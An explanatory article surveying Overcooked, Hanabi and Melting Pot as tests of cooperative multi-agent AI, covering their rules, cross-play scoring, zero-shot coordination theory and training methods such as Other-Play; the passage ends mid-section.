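# Overcooked, Hanabi and Melting Pot as tests of cooperative AI

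## The three testbeds and how they are scored

Overcooked, Hanabi and Melting Pot are software environments in which researchers test whether artificial agents can cooperate. Overcooked is a shared kitchen on a grid. Hanabi is a card game in which players see every hand except their own, and Melting Pot is a large collection of simulated worlds in which agents often have conflicting interests. Most agents in these tests are trained by reinforcement learning, in which they act, receive a numerical reward, and adjust their behaviour to collect more of it.

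Researchers are most interested in how agents cooperate with strangers. Self-driving cars from competing manufacturers, for example, will meet on the road without having trained together, and they can collide even though neither gains from a crash. Games let researchers stage such first meetings thousands of times at little cost and score each one.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "miscoordination" for failures of cooperation among agents with the same goal, and "conflict" for failures among agents whose goals differ. Teams in Overcooked and Hanabi share a goal, so they can fail to cooperate only through miscoordination. Most of Melting Pot's worlds also allow conflict.

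### Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, reduced the commercial video game *Overcooked* to a small research environment. They wanted a task in which coordination is hard, and they thought existing environments had not been designed for that. A program that plays a two-player competitive game can safely assume a perfect opponent, because the opponent's mistakes only help the program. That assumption is dangerous in a game with a shared payoff. In their small example, an agent aims for a joint reward of 8 by counting on its human partner to take the best option, but gets only 1 when the person chooses differently. They therefore expected agents trained only with other agents to do much worse with people, and they built the environment to test this.

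In Overcooked, two cooks stand on a grid that holds onion dispensers, dish dispensers, pots, a serving area and plain counters. At each time step, a cook moves up, down, left or right, stays put, or interacts with the tile in front to pick something up or put it down. A soup takes three onions and then 20 time steps in the pot. One of the cooks must fetch a dish, fill it with soup and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and nothing else counts towards the score. In the original experiments, a game lasts 400 time steps.

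Both cooks see the whole kitchen and each other at every step. As *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes, this leaves the partner's behaviour as the only source of coordination problems. Carroll and colleagues describe a moment in which one soup is ready and another pot still lacks an onion. The person stands near the finished soup and the dishes, while the agent stands at the unfinished pot. In this layout, the fastest plan is for the person to turn round and add the onion and for the agent to deliver the soup. But the person reaches for a dish. An agent that expects the fastest plan keeps walking towards its own dish dispenser, so both cooks fetch dishes for one soup and nobody brings the onion.

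How much the cooks need each other depends on the map, or layout. Carroll and colleagues used five:

- *Cramped Room* is a small shared space in which the cooks easily bump into each other.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* gives each cook a separate half of the kitchen. The serving area is close to the pots on one side and the ingredients are close on the other, so the team does best if each cook takes the job that is quick from where they stand.
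- *Coordination Ring* is a narrow loop. The cooks have to travel between opposite corners without blocking each other, which in practice means going round in the same direction.
- *Forced Coordination* puts a counter between the cooks, with the onions and dishes on one side and the pots and serving area on the other. Neither cook can serve a soup alone.
- *Counter Circuit* is a corridor around a long central counter. A cook can carry onions all the way round, or pass them across the counter, which is faster but depends on a partner who picks them up.

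These five layouts remain the usual ones for testing. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), for example, reports its Overcooked results separately for each.

Agents can share a reward even when one of them could do the whole task alone. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) observes that researchers in this field label an environment cooperative whenever the agents share a reward, and mentions the divided Overcooked kitchens as cases where the cooperative structure is easier to see. In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit, one competent cook can perform every step, so a fair score may reflect one good cook and a partner who does little harm. In Forced Coordination, any score above zero proves that both cooks contributed. The original kitchens also give neither cook private knowledge that the other might need, and Gessler, Ellis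 and colleagues (2025) designed a successor, *OvercookedV2*, to fill this gap.

### Hanabi

Private knowledge is central to Hanabi. The game was already popular and had won the 2013 Spiel des Jahres award when Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed it as a benchmark in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019). The researchers, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google Brain, also released a free program for running the game, the Hanabi Learning Environment. They chose Hanabi because play centres on reasoning about other players' beliefs and intentions, which psychologists call theory of mind. They hoped that techniques for such reasoning would later help machines work with people.

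In Hanabi, two to five players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player can see every hand but their own. Each hand has five cards in games with two or three players, and four cards in games with four or five. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The players work together to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

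On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player picks a teammate and a colour or a rank, then points out all the matching cards in that teammate's hand, for example "your first and third cards are red". Each hint uses one of the group's eight shared information tokens. Discarding a card restores a token but permanently removes the card from the game. A play succeeds if the card comes next on its colour's stack. Otherwise the group loses the card and one of its three lives. A player may play a card without knowing anything about it.

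The game ends when the stacks are complete, when the group loses its third life, or one round after someone draws the last card. Each card on a stack is worth a point, for a maximum of 25, but a group that loses all three lives scores 0. Much of the earlier research on Hanabi instead counted the cards played before the third mistake. Bard and colleagues found signs that this choice considerably affects scores with unfamiliar teammates, because such teams misread hints and run out of lives. Scores under the two rules should not be compared directly.

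Two players can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi. They start with 8 and can regain up to 17 by discarding cards and 4 by completing stacks. Larger groups can give fewer. Identifying both the colour and the rank of 25 cards, one card at a time, would take 50 hints. A single hint can cover several cards, but there are still too few for the players to learn everything they need from the literal content of hints.

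So players read more into a hint than its literal content. Suppose Ana holds a red 1 and a yellow 1, the red stack is empty, and the yellow stack already has its 1. Ben could point out both 1s, but the yellow one is useless, so Ben points out Ana's only red card instead. The hint itself gives Ana the card's colour but not its rank. But Ben would probably not have used a token on a card Ana could not play, so Ana concludes that it is the red 1 and plays it. Ana may even work out that another card in the hand is a useless 1, because otherwise Ben could have hinted at the rank.

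A shared rule like this, for acting or for reading a signal, is a convention, and it works only if the partner follows it too. A sensible stranger might guess Ana and Ben's rule, but other conventions are arbitrary. When Bard and colleagues examined their trained agents, they found one that used colour hints to mark the teammate's fourth card as safe to discard, and another that used different colours to indicate which card the teammate should play. Each code worked well within its own team, but if agents from the two teams played together, one could mistake a hint to discard a card for a hint to play one.

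Bard and colleagues therefore set two separate challenges. In the first, a learning algorithm controls every player and tries to find the best joint strategy, like a group of friends who have agreed on everything beforehand. In the second, an agent joins unfamiliar teammates drawn from a pool. They recommend letting the agent first watch ten games the teammates play among themselves, so that the test focuses on recognising what other players intend.

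### Melting Pot

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) names Overcooked and Hanabi as examples of pure common interest, meaning that whatever raises one player's payoff also raises everyone else's. Most of Melting Pot consists of mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. These games raise questions of trust and commitment that a team with a single reward never faces.

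Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues at DeepMind and Google Brain created Melting Pot and described it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). They argued that multi-agent reinforcement learning had no widely accepted test set, and that existing suites did not focus mainly on performance in unfamiliar situations. Building even one new test world takes a lot of work, much like designing a new computer game. But agents are part of one another's environment, so changing the co-players makes a familiar world a new problem. Researchers can therefore train new co-players by machine instead of designing new worlds by hand.

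Each Melting Pot test, called a scenario, combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the world, with its map, objects, rules and rewards. The background population is a set of agents supplied by the designers. Researchers may train their own agents, the focal population, on the substrate for as long as they like, but these agents don't meet the background population until the test.

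The first release had over 80 scenarios, with 2 to 16 players at a time. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to more than 250 scenarios on more than 50 substrates and broadened its purpose. They argued that research on the basic abilities of AI systems usually treats each system as if it were alone in the world and leaves others to examine the social consequences afterwards. In their view, a test with many interacting agents would reveal those consequences earlier.

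The substrate Clean Up illustrates how the worlds work. Seven players live beside an orchard and a river, and each apple earns one point for only the player who collects it. Pollution builds up in the river at a steady rate. The dirtier the water, the more slowly apples grow, and past a certain level of pollution they stop growing altogether. Any player can clean the river, but only from a short distance, so cleaning means leaving the orchard. Players can also fire a beam that removes another player from the game for 50 time steps. The group does best if somebody keeps the river clean, but each player does best, at least for a while, by leaving the cleaning to others.

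In most substrates, an agent also sees only a window of 11 by 11 tiles, which extends nine rows ahead, one row behind and five columns to either side. An agent picking apples may not see who is at the river. Agents are not told the rules either, so they have to discover by experiment that dirty water and missing apples are connected.

The same substrate yields very different tests. One Clean Up scenario tests whether four focal players can keep cooperating alongside three background players who eat apples and never clean. In another, three focal players join four altruists who always clean, regardless of what the others do. The focal players do best here by eating apples, and Agapiou and colleagues point out that the scenario penalises them for wasting time on cleaning. A high score in Melting Pot is thus a sign that the agents adapted to the other players, but not necessarily that they helped.

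The main score is the focal per-capita return, which is the total reward of the focal players divided by their number. The score is 25 whether three focal players collect 40, 35 and 0 apples or 25 each, even though the player with no apples may have done all the cleaning. The designers suggest secondary measures for such questions, including how well the background players do and how evenly rewards are spread among them.

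Melting Pot's Collaborative Cooking substrates include all five of Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked layouts, with tomatoes in place of onions, plus two larger maps for six and nine players. Scores on the shared layouts are not comparable between the two testbeds because the conditions differ. The cooks in Melting Pot see only part of the kitchen. Agapiou and colleagues also trained their agents without the extra rewards that most Overcooked studies add during training to guide agents towards a first soup, and they give this as the reason their cooking scores look so low.

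### Partners, scores and the gap between them

The first two testbeds share a mathematical model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It describes a team that shares one reward while each member sees only part of the situation. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026), a Dec-POMDP has a number of agents, a set of possible states of the world, and a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent. A transition function gives the probability of the next state, given the current state and every agent's action. An observation function determines what each agent sees, and a single reward function R determines the reward for the whole team. The model also includes a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

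An agent's policy π is its rule for acting: it takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible action. The quality of a team's joint policy is its expected discounted reward,

J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where Rₜ is the team's reward at time step t. Hanabi fits this description directly. Overcooked is the simple case in which every agent's observation contains the full state. Melting Pot's substrates keep the partial views but give each player a separate reward function, and so most of them fall outside the model.

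Self-play evaluates agents with the partners they trained with, usually copies of themselves, while cross-play evaluates them with partners from separate training runs. Training typically includes random choices, so two runs of the same program can settle on different conventions. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that must avoid collisions. In self-play, each pair learns to swerve left or right, and either habit works perfectly within the pair, but robots from different pairs will crash half the time.

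The difference between the two scores is the SP-XP gap. To compute it, researchers train the same algorithm several times and pair every run with every other. In the invented Overcooked example below, the rows show which of three runs, A, B or C, supplied the first cook, and the columns show which supplied the second.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| **B** | 80 | 220 | 40 |
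| **C** | 120 | 40 | 180 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which average (200 + 220 + 180) / 3 = 200. The other six cells are cross-play scores and average (60 + 140 + 80 + 40 + 120 + 40) / 6 = 80. The gap is 200 − 80 = 120 points, or six soups a game. The scores for A with B and B with A differ because the two seats may not be equivalent. To score a single pair, researchers average both seatings, which gives 70 for A and B.

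The gap means little unless the self-play score is decent, because agents that never deliver a soup have a gap of zero. For this reason, Wolski and colleagues discarded training set-ups that fell below a threshold. An average can also hide a pattern. In the example, A and C score 130 points together while B and C score only 40, which suggests that A and C have learned similar habits. Wolski and colleagues report that real cross-play scores do tend to cluster this way, so a handful of runs may miss some of the clusters.

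These tests use separate runs of one program as strangers, but such runs differ far less than the products of two companies would. To see whether this matters, Wolski and colleagues varied the code of one algorithm in ways that independent programmers might, and tested the resulting agents in Yokai, a recent alternative to Hanabi. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version of the code and 4.85 with partners from a different version. The small difference suggests that runs of one program are a reasonable substitute, although the study covers only one algorithm in one game.

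Cross-play is the standard measure for zero-shot coordination, the problem of cooperating at the first meeting with a partner that trained independently, usually by the same algorithm. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced zero-shot coordination as a problem for designers who may agree on a general learning method, but not on what their agents will do in any particular game. For example, two players might each have to pull one of ten levers, scoring a point if they choose the same one. If nothing distinguishes the levers, they can only guess, and they match one time in ten. If one lever is worth 0.9 instead of 1, two players who think the problem through will both pull it, because it is the only lever they can single out, and they score 0.9 for certain. Choosing at random among the other nine would score 0.11 on average. Agents that train together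 have no reason to pick the 0.9 lever, since they can settle on one worth 1.

Ad hoc teamwork is the older and broader problem of cooperating without preparation with any partner, including people. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) list its assumptions: the agent has had no chance to coordinate beforehand, it cannot change how its teammates behave, and all of them share an objective, though some may also have private aims. They treat zero-shot coordination as the special case in which every agent receives identical rewards. Hu and colleagues instead say that an ad hoc teammate typically learns about its partners during play, whereas in zero-shot coordination the policy is fixed before the agents meet and the partner has prepared for the same kind of test. The broader problem now also covers language models, and *The Collaboration Gap* (2025)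 examines how they work together in ordinary language without an agreed protocol.

By either definition, an Overcooked agent paired with a person is doing ad hoc teamwork, and so is a Hanabi agent that joins a pool of unknown teammates. Melting Pot's tests are "zero-shot" in the sense that agents may not train further during the test, but the background players did not come from the same algorithm as the focal players and often do not share their goals.

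These differences make direct comparison difficult. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports tests of one method in a partly hidden Overcooked kitchen and a Melting Pot mining world. The method was paired with 12 partners with different behavioural preferences in the kitchen, and with three of Melting Pot's own bots in the mining world. The paper cautions that using those bots rules out a direct comparison across benchmarks. The table shows how the testbeds differ in their usual form.

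| | Overcooked | Hanabi | Melting Pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | None; both cooks see the whole kitchen | Each player's own hand and the order of the deck | Whatever lies outside a small window around the agent; agents must also discover the rules |
| Incentives | One reward for the team | One score for the team | A separate reward for each player; mostly mixed motives |
| Number of players | 2 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 16 |
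| Source of unfamiliar partners | Separate training runs, models of human play, people | Separate training runs, pools of trained or hand-written agents, people | Background populations that come with the suite |
| Score | 20 points per soup, usually over 400 time steps | 0 to 25 points; 0 after the third lost life | Average reward of the focal players, on a scale that varies by substrate |

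## What the rules of each game demand, according to theory

The rules of a game fix what each player can see, who gets which reward, and whether there is one best way to play or several. This is enough to predict, before anyone has trained an agent, some of the ways strangers fail when they play together and some of the differences between Overcooked, Hanabi and Melting Pot.

### Three causes of a gap

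A large SP-XP gap does not show why agents do worse with strangers. Gessler and colleagues separate three causes.

Some policies are poor because training can be unstable or get stuck at a mediocre policy that no small change improves. Suppose four runs train in Forced Coordination. Two score 200 points both with their own copies and with each other, while the other two never deliver a soup. Self-play averages (200 + 200 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 100. Only two of the twelve ordered cross-play pairings put two competent cooks together, so cross-play averages 400 / 12, or about 33. Training each run better on its own would close this 67-point gap.

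Other policies are good but brittle. Two training runs may learn the same strategy with small differences in movement or timing, such as where a cook leaves a spare dish. These differences are harmless in themselves, but they can put the partner in a situation that never came up in training, where it may do something useless. The solution is better state coverage, which means training the agent on more of the situations a partner may cause.

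Finally, agents can follow incompatible conventions, like the robots that learned to swerve in different directions. Gessler and colleagues call only this case a "true coordination challenge". Brittle policies and incompatible conventions can produce very similar cross-play scores, but two small guessing games show how they differ.

### Cat and Dog, and a game that resembles it

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game now known as Cat and Dog. Alice sees an animal, either a cat or a dog, and Bob does not. Alice can turn on a light bulb or leave it off without losing points. She can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game at once for 1 point. If the game goes on, Bob either guesses the animal, for +10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess, for 0.5 points. The two players share all gains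 and losses.

Alice and Bob can use one of two codes, in which "on" means either cat or dog. Bob is always right if they use the same code and always wrong if they use opposite ones. The table gives the team's expected score, assuming a stranger is equally likely to use either code.

| What the players do | Partner with the same code | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Alice signals with the light, Bob guesses | 10 | ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0 |
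| Alice removes the barrier, Bob guesses | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Alice ends the game | 1 | 1 |
| Alice signals, Bob declines to guess | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Agents that train together have an incentive to adopt a code, because a code scores 10 instead of 5. When Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play and then mixed them, about half of the pairings scored +10 and the rest −10. More self-play would not have helped, since the agents in each original pair already played perfectly together.

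If p is the probability that Bob uses the same code and acts on it, signalling with the light earns Alice 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average. This exceeds the sure 5 from revealing the animal only when p is above 0.75. Real strangers often do better than a coin flip because they share associations. For example, people who lose a friend in New York can often guess where to meet, since some places stand out. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* excludes such help by assuming that the players share only the structure of the game, with no labels for their actions. Revealing the animal is therefore the best choice for strangers without a common culture, unless more than three in four of them would read a lit bulb the same way. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, play the game with language models, which do read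 the labels, and still treat revealing the animal as the best strategy for strangers.

Gessler and colleagues changed the rules slightly to make the Button Game. Alice again sees the animal, but now she presses one of N buttons, which are wired to 2N light bulbs. If she presses button a, bulb 2a lights up for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal, scoring +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. With three buttons, numbered 0 to 2, the bulbs run from 0 to 5. Even-numbered bulbs always mean cat and odd-numbered bulbs always mean dog, whichever button Alice presses.

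So Alice and Bob have nothing to agree on. Yet agents trained in self-play fail with strangers here too. If Bob's training partner always pressed button 1, Bob has only seen bulbs 2 and 3. A new Alice who presses button 2 lights bulb 4 or 5, and Bob doesn't know how to respond. Gessler and colleagues also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. This Bob saw every bulb in training and scored perfectly with every Alice.

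Training with random partners would not help in Cat and Dog. If Alice uses the light at random, Bob learns that it carries no information and takes the 0.5 points. If Bob guesses at random, Alice should end the game for 1 point, and agents that Hu and colleagues trained to respond to a random partner learned to do this. Wider experience in the Button Game reveals an existing rule, but the only reliable rule in Cat and Dog is to show Bob the animal, which is worthwhile only if Bob then guesses sensibly.

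### Overcooked: a plan both cooks can work out

Both cooks in Overcooked see the whole kitchen, so neither has a secret like Alice's. Gessler and colleagues use this to argue that the game is not a hard coordination problem in principle. Each cook could work out every optimal plan for the pair from the current state, without knowing what happened earlier, then pick one and carry out their half. Two such cooks would fail only if they picked plans that clash right away.

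Clashes can happen when several plans are equally good. Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* describes a general model for teams of this kind, in which the remaining coordination problem is getting everyone to follow the same optimal joint action. In Coordination Ring, both cooks can go clockwise or both can go anticlockwise, but if one picks each, they meet head-on. Both can see that they are stuck, and if they then choose again at random, they match half the time. On average they waste one attempt before they succeed, which is a small loss in a game of 400 steps. Trained agents may not choose again, however, and two cooks who each wait for the other to give way can stay stuck until time runs out.

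Players cannot always settle such ties, even when they see everything their partner does. *A New Formalism* gives an example with two levers and two rounds. The players earn 1 point in a round if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they do not, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. In the first round they can only guess, so they score 0 on average. If they match, both can repeat their choice in the second round, or both can switch to the other lever. If they don't match, they guess again. If both players follow the same rule, they expect ½ × 1 = 0.5 points over the two rounds. But if one repeats and the other switches, they miss in the second round whenever they matched in the first, and the expected total is −0.5. Other-Play, a training method by Hu and colleagues that relabels the game at random to discourage arbitrary choices, does not settle whether to repeat or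 switch. Most people would presumably repeat because it is simpler, but the game does not reward simplicity.

The full-observability argument also assumes that a cook can work out a good plan from any state, which real agents may not be able to do. A trained agent has only learned what to do in states like those it has seen, and it may see few in Overcooked because the kitchen usually starts the same way and every action has a predictable effect. Gessler and colleagues point out that in any game like this, some optimal pair of policies needs only the time step and which player it is controlling. Two cooks could therefore get the best possible self-play score by memorising 400 moves each and never looking at each other, but one late step by a new partner would ruin the routine.

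The argument also depends on the partner carrying out the other half of an optimal plan. In Carroll and colleagues' example, the person instead reached for a dish when the fastest plan required an onion. The agent could see everything in the kitchen but still needed to predict what that person would do next. So the argument is strong for zero-shot coordination between capable agents, but much weaker for ad hoc teamwork with people.

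In theory, then, brittle policies are the likely main cause of gaps in Overcooked, and the choice between equally good plans is a second cause in layouts such as Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues tested this by training agents from a wider range of starting states. It also follows that hiding part of the kitchen need not change much if a cook can infer what is out of view, so OvercookedV2 adds a randomly chosen recipe that, in some layouts, only one cook can see. Some of these layouts pose the same problem as Cat and Dog, because the cook who knows the recipe can either invent a code with ingredients on a counter or give up some reward to press a button that displays the recipe.

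### Hanabi: how actions become signals

In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, so they give hints about other players' cards and rely on hints about their own. They therefore have to interpret their partners' earlier actions as well as predict their later ones. Hu and colleagues' *Off-Belief Learning* calls the literal content of a hint grounded information, because it is true whoever gives the hint.

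How much more Ana should read into one of Ben's colour hints depends entirely on Ben's policy. Suppose a green card in Ana's hand has a 25% chance of being playable before any hint. Suppose also that Ben would point it out with probability 0.9 if it were playable and 0.1 if not. By Bayes' rule, after the hint the chance that the card is playable is

(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.225 / 0.3 = 75%.

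If Ben hints at random, the chance stays at 25%. If he uses colour hints to mark cards that are safe to discard, which reverses the probabilities, it falls to about 4%. Ana sees the same table and hears the same hint in all three cases, but playing the card will probably succeed in one and almost certainly lose a life in another.

Hanabi differs formally from Overcooked, where a player who can see the kitchen does not need to know how it got that way. Hu and colleagues note that in Hanabi the expected value of a policy from one player's point of view is not well defined until one specifies how everybody played up to that point. Conventions can also build on one another. Once partners agree that a certain hint means "play this card", a player who receives the hint but does not play the card may be signalling that something else is more urgent.

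Agents can handle hidden information without inventing arbitrary codes. In off-belief learning, an agent treats all past moves as if a random player had made them, and so keeps only the literal content of hints. Because it still expects sensible play from now on, it gives hints that a partner can use. Hu and colleagues proved that this method has a single solution once the starting policy and one setting are fixed, so independent runs should arrive at the same policy. Without any conventions, their agents averaged 20.92 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, compared with about 24 for agents with conventions.

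Conventions therefore add roughly three points to a good team's score. With a stranger, misread hints can lose the team three lives and with them its whole score. Cat and Dog involves much the same bet, since using the code earns 5 points more than removing the barrier if the partner shares the code, and 15 points less if the partner uses the opposite one.

### Melting Pot: coordinated and still badly off

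So far, whatever was good for one player was good for the other. In most Melting Pot substrates it need not be, and players can predict each other perfectly and still do badly. The usual way to describe the problem is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. R is the reward each gets if both cooperate, and P is what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, for temptation, and the cooperator gets S, for sucker. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the game a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

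1. R > P, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S, so cooperating together is better than being the only one to cooperate.
3. 2R > T + S, so cooperating together also beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The fourth condition gives players a reason to defect. If T > R, a player may defect out of greed, to exploit a cooperator. If P > S, a player may defect out of fear that the other player will defect. Leibo and colleagues illustrate these possibilities with three classic games.

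| | R | S | T | P | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Fear |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects gets 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Each player does better by defecting in both cases, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes mutual defection as a non-optimal Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone.

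If two agents from separate training runs both always defect, each correctly expects the other to defect. Their self-play and cross-play scores are both 1, so the SP-XP gap is zero. That is a perfect result by the standard measure of zero-shot coordination, even though the agents score only a third of what they could have. Wider experience or a shared convention for reading signals would not help by itself, because neither agent is mistaken about anything. They would need a reason to cooperate, such as a partner who rewards cooperation in later rounds.

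The other two games also involve a coordination problem. In Stag Hunt, a player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability p expects 4p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) from defecting, so cooperating is better when p exceeds one half. The players' problem is a lack of confidence in each other, as in Cat and Dog. In Chicken, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, so they need to settle who cooperates, and they disagree about who it should be.

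Melting Pot includes substrates based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and on Chicken. Players collect items that stand for cooperating or defecting, and when two players meet, their collections determine the payoffs. But in most substrates, no single item or action amounts to cooperation. Leibo and colleagues' 2017 paper classifies whole policies instead. In its game Gathering, two players pick apples and can temporarily remove each other with a beam. Policies that seldom fire the beam count as cooperative, those that fire it often count as defecting, and some in between may count as neither. The researchers then pair cooperative and defecting policies in each combination and use the average rewards as R, S, T and P. If these values meet the four conditions from some state of the game, the game is a sequential social dilemma. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) checks the conditions for each player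 separately, which allows for players with unequal payoffs.

Melting Pot's scoring rules add a coordination problem of their own. Leibo and colleagues draw each focal player independently from the trained population, so the training algorithm cannot assign fixed jobs. If a training run in Clean Up produces one dedicated cleaner and six apple pickers, a scenario with four focal players has a (6/7)⁴, or about 54%, chance of including no cleaner. If the three background players never clean either, the river fills with pollution unless one of the pickers can switch to cleaning. The designers intended this because they want agents that find their roles during play.

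### Which findings should carry over

Brittle policies can appear in any game too large to explore fully, so methods that broaden an agent's training should help in all three testbeds. They might be nearly enough in Overcooked, but in Hanabi they should close only part of the gap, because an agent that has seen every possible hint still has to guess what a particular partner means by it.

A good cross-play score in Overcooked is weak evidence about Hanabi, because an agent can get one without inferring hidden facts from what its partner does. It is also doubtful that success in Hanabi tells us much about Overcooked. Off-belief learning mainly addresses how to interpret moves made by players with private information, and the original Overcooked has no private information. The method's guarantee of a single solution also applies only when players take turns, as they do in Hanabi. If two players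 must choose between two equally good levers at the same moment, the method reduces to ordinary self-play and can settle on either lever. Hu and colleagues note that one can put simultaneous moves into an artificial order, but the order may change the resulting policy.

Even within a single game, a result with one kind of partner may not hold with another. In the lever game, the lever worth 0.9 is the right choice only with a stranger who has reasoned the same way. It scores nothing with a partner from self-play training, because such a partner always pulls one of the nine levers worth 1. *A New Formalism* notes that the best response to a population of such partners is to pick one of those nine at random. An algorithm that does well in zero-shot coordination may therefore do badly in ad hoc teamwork, and vice versa.

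Players in Overcooked and Hanabi always receive the same reward, so T equals S. The second condition, R > S, then guarantees R > T, which rules out greed. These games therefore cannot show whether an agent will resist the temptation to exploit a cooperator in Melting Pot. Fear is still possible. In Counter Circuit, for example, a cook who doubts the partner may carry onions all the way round instead of passing them across the counter. Findings about when agents trust a partner enough to take the better but riskier option might carry over to Melting Pot worlds like Stag Hunt.

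The theory of zero-shot coordination also assumes that the rules are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else does, and so on. In *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) accept this assumption for Overcooked and Hanabi but argue that it rarely holds outside games. If one designer's copy of the lever game lists lever 3 as the odd one out and another's lists lever 7, both agents can reason perfectly and still choose different levers. Melting Pot's agents have to discover the rules by playing, so results that depend on common knowledge may not apply even in its purely cooperative worlds.

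Theory also doesn't guarantee that findings from one social dilemma will apply to another. Leibo and colleagues' 2017 paper compares Gathering with Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase prey and both earn a reward if they are close together at the capture. By average rewards, both games are Prisoner's Dilemmas. Yet the researchers found a factor that makes cooperation more likely to emerge in one game and less likely in the other, because learning to cooperate takes different skills in each.

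## Experiments that pair independently trained agents

If the theory is right, independently trained agents should fail together in Hanabi mainly because they interpret hints differently, and in Overcooked mainly because they reach situations they never saw in training. Researchers have tested both ideas by changing how agents train and measuring how much the gap between self-play and cross-play scores shrinks.

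### Hanabi: removing codes that depend on colour names

For their Other-Play experiments, Hu and colleagues began with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. They trained 12 SAD agents, using four neural network designs with three random seeds each. A seed determines the random choices in a training run. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when playing with each other.

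The independently trained Hanabi agents had learned incompatible conventions. One agent hinted at a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, while another interpreted the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

Other-Play is a change to self-play that makes such codes useless during training. Ordinary self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest score J(π¹, π²), where π¹ and π² are the policies of the two players. Other-Play instead maximises

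E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where φ is a relabelling of the game, drawn at random from all those that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 relabellings. The expression φ(π²) stands for the partner's policy with the colour names swapped.

Before every training game, the program randomly assigns each player a new set of colour names and translates what the player sees and does to match. Suppose Ana and Ben start to develop a code in which a red hint means "discard your first card" and a blue hint means "play your second card". When Ben gives a hint he sees as red, Ana may see it as blue and play her second card. Over many games, the code works no better than chance, so the players stop using it. A rule such as "I point out a card by its colour when you should keep it" works under any names, so the players can keep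 using it.

Hu and colleagues also proved that Other-Play is the best learning method that designers can agree on if they have no shared labels. Without shared labels, each designer's program is equally likely to produce any of the relabelled versions of a policy. A policy's Other-Play score equals the average score of two players who each pick one of those versions at random, so Other-Play trains agents to play with partners from other designers' programs. The proof assumes that the designers can supply all the game's symmetries to the program.

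Adding Other-Play to SAD raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged, at 23.93. The cross-play score rose slightly more, to 17.65, when Hu and colleagues instead used no relabelling and trained SAD agents to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, safe to discard or neither. The researchers think this extra task encourages agents to rely on the literal content of hints. Agents with both changes reached a cross-play score of 22.07.

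Other-Play cannot remove an arbitrary code that treats all colours alike, because relabelling the colours leaves the code unchanged. One of the SAD agents trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Hu and colleagues also found that agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with partners from other training runs, while those with more complex networks developed more varied strategies and did worse with each other.

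### Hanabi: building conventions from a common starting point

Off-belief learning deals with arbitrary codes of every kind and does not need a list of symmetries. As the previous section explained, an agent interprets past moves as if a random player had made them, but expects sensible play from now on. Hu and colleagues implemented this for Hanabi in several steps:

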